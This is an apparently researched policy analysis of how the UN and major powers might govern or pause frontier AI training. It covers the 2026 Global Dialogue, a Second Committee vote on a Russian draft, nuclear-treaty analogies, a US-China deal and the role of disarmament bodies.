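Accounts of attendance at the Dialogue differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the chairs' count of delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Dialogue as the first AI forum where all 193 member states sat at the same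 table. All 193 could attend, but by the chairs' count about 30 sent no delegation.

The Dialogue ended with a summary by the chairs, which does not bind any government. Tammsaar hoped that coalitions of participants would continue the work, according to the Global Network Initiative. Natorski found this pattern across international talks on AI, where companies and campaigners take part but states control the agenda and the negotiations, and their agreements are not legally binding.

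The Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supports both bodies. It grew out of the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, and is the closest thing the UN has to the AI office that the advisory body wanted. It could reasonably collect test results and incident reports from governments, but it has no inspectors.

### Why supporters of AI rules voted against a text on AI

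The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, passed without a vote. The United States led it, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors, according to Mills. In late November 2026 the Second Committee had to vote on a Russian draft about the UN's role in AI, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The draft has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military uses. One paragraph calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. No account of the draft mentions a limit on AI development.

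The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant gives 42. The higher number is more likely because it brings the total to 183 states, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms and one fewer than in its vote on trade. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

Many of the 57 opponents want rules for AI. Norway voted against, though it and Finland had launched the September call for control of frontier models. The European Union has the first comprehensive AI law. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The British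 delegate said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected instead that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

Most of these governments objected to how Russia had gone about it, so their votes are weak evidence of whether they would accept limits on AI. Mexico voted in favour but had a related concern, and asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Distrust of Russia probably played a part too, though none of the reported statements mentions it. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, accused Western countries of using pretexts to put off important decisions.

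The vote suggests that a more demanding text would be hard to pass. The 79 supporters made up 58% of the states voting for or against. That is enough for a resolution on development, but a moratorium presented as a security measure might need two-thirds in the full Assembly, which would have been 91 of those 136 votes. The resolutions on military AI easily won more than two-thirds, but their demands were very limited.

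### Could states copy the IAEA?

In a 2023 survey cited by Natorski, Maas and Villalobos mapped 47 proposals from researchers for AI institutions. Mills describes the institution in the September call as modelled on the IAEA, but the leaders who made the call did not name the IAEA. According to the President of the Republic of Finland, they asked UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" as well as to consider a new body.

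*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), an early United Nations University paper on the question, concluded that states could not "copy-paste" any existing institution, because the institutional models available were too hard to enforce, too slow or a poor fit for AI. A few companies, mostly American, held most of the safety expertise and computing power. Tests could uncover dangerous abilities but could not prove that a model was safe. Unlike uranium, a released model could also be copied by anyone.

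Hausenloy and Dennis therefore wanted the UN to build norms and consensus, and to put off technical regulation until it had more capacity. They also recommended that the UN consult countries on how much global risk from AI is acceptable, and "advocate for the halting of dangerous research".

Their point about expertise still holds, though it now applies to China as well as the United States. The plan to buy time looks weaker than it did in 2023, because AI has advanced a great deal since then while the UN has gained little technical capacity. Norms may still be the most the UN can produce soon, but waiting has not brought it closer to running an inspectorate.

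*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could easily see an American proposal to freeze frontier AI training as a similar attempt.

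The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an understanding of what would make their rivalry stable.

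Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that digital systems are hard to detect. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas after Hiroshima nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb would do. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, because we can learn even from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. A shock can also make governments consider ideas they would normally dismiss. Between 1944 and 1951, for example, influential people seriously discussed giving up national control of the bomb. The AI break-ins of 2026 may have had a similar but smaller effect.

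The IAEA's history suggests that an AI agency modelled on it would arrive late. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but comprehensive inspections of countries without nuclear weapons began only in the 1970s, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers never had to accept the same inspections. An AI agency would need to begin with the United States and China, two of those five powers.

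States could still borrow methods from the IAEA, such as national accounts that international inspectors check, but they cannot borrow the bargain behind the agency, in which the strongest countries asked others to give up a weapon and kept their own.

### An agreement among a few powers

The United States and China could settle the main terms of a halt faster than any UN body, which is why the draft agreement by MIRI's researchers starts with them. But Hatz reports that critics of such "club" approaches expect them to widen the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't. Under one proposal, "Chips for Peace", member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share AI's benefits widely and limit non-members' access to chips. Poorer countries would get something in return for joining, but they would have to accept rules they had not written or risk losing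 access to chips.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty grew from a deal between two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, which submitted identical drafts in 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then won stronger promises on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Almost every country has since joined. Many members complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm, and they would look for the same weakness in an AI treaty.

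Hatz gives two reasons for caution about a smaller deal limited to sharing safety methods, though it might seem an easier start. A study of nuclear safety cooperation by Ding found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, since each side may expose secrets. In a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, investment in safety can increase the overall danger by encouraging rivals to deploy immature systems sooner. If the two powers shared safety methods but set no limit on pace, they could race with more confidence.

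### Is frontier AI a disarmament matter?

Supporters of putting AI under the UN's disarmament bodies can point to their long experience with treaties. Negotiators in Geneva worked out how international inspectors could enter private chemical plants, a problem no civilian AI body has had to consider. Supporters also cite the First Committee's universal membership. That is an advantage over a small group of powerful states, but the civilian forums, the Second Committee and the Global Dialogue, are also open to every state.

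The best argument for these offices to lead is AI's link to security, which France also relied on when it took AI to the Security Council. A halt would need the agreement of arms control and defence officials. Governments would send those officials to disarmament talks, but would be less likely to send them to a development committee.

The UN's division between military and civilian AI is an obvious problem, because training a general-purpose model fits neither category well.

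Advocates can reply that disarmament treaties already cover civilian activity. The Biological Weapons Convention applies to any germ or toxin, whoever holds it, and bans types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It is a good precedent for banning AI systems designed to make weapons, but a poor one for a general pause, because the convention allows peaceful work and a pause would stop training regardless of its purpose. Hatz found that scholars tend to avoid even calling AI competition as a whole an "arms race", because the technology has so many other uses.

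States could bring the two sides together without settling that question. The First Committee has held joint meetings on outer space with the Fourth Committee, which handles the peaceful uses of space. It could hold similar meetings on AI with the Second Committee.

Developing countries have more reason to worry about access. Arms control often comes with export restrictions that a few supplier countries set among themselves. For AI, these could leave countries that did not create the danger with fewer chips and worse models. Cuba told the Second Committee that developing countries need a real role in creating AI and setting its rules. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part fully in the next Dialogue. China has offered developing countries training and, in its Xiong'an Vision of October 2026, more cooperation on open-source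 AI. It also wants to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

A treaty could address this by guaranteeing access to existing models and to computing power for research. The nuclear, chemical and biological treaties all promise peaceful cooperation, but developing countries have long complained that these promises produced little. Those countries would do well to ask for a commitment they can measure, such as a reserved share of computing time.

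The risk of blockage has the most recent evidence, namely Russia's tactics in the talks on autonomous weapons and the American refusal to discuss emerging technologies in the Disarmament Commission. Defenders of the disarmament route could reply that states can get around a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that UNODA supported. Within days the General Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

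But none of the three was a leading arms exporter, and the United States, which was, voted in favour. In talks on a moratorium, the countries that had to stop would probably be the ones blocking agreement, and outvoting them would not shut down their data centres. Moving the talks to the civilian track would not help much, because the United States has objected there too.

### A possible division of labour

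The arguments support giving the offices part of the work but not the lead. UNODA is well suited to work on a ban on AI designed to make weapons, and on the clauses that would stop armed forces from continuing forbidden training. The countries where AI training takes place would have to set the general limit on it.

| Task | Who could do it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the danger, and later whether it has passed | Scientific panel | Its reports may not prescribe policy, and the United States opposed its appointment |
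| Agree the limit on training | United States and China, with DPPA mediating if both ask | Other countries would have no say at first |
| Turn the limit into a wider treaty with military clauses | First Committee and UNODA | The United States rejects the UN as the place for this |
| Negotiate access for poorer countries | Global Dialogue and the technology office | Neither has money to offer |
| Check compliance | Rival national institutes at first, then a new agency | Inspectors could learn commercial and military secrets |

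The order matters because a treaty or agency without the United States and China would have little frontier training to restrain. The United States would object to most of the proposals in the table. It might accept a direct deal with China if it came to fear an accident more than losing its lead, but the Trump administration has promised to keep racing. China would like the UN's role in the plan but distrust the limit, which would keep it in second place. It could ask for access to American chips or models in return for accepting the limit, which Washington would find hard to grant.

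Russia would dislike being left out of the opening deal, and would probably demand consensus once the talks reached the UN. European governments could support nearly all of this, but would want a place in the first round because their companies and public services depend on the models. Many developing countries would recognise the sequence of an opening deal followed by UN talks from nuclear history, and would have reason to insist on settling the terms of access before they signed.

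Campaigners would object to the delay, because under this plan nothing stops until the United States and China agree, and neither has shown any sign of wanting to. Giving UNODA the lead would not remove it, but governments could shorten it by preparing the wider treaty and training inspectors before the two powers are ready.
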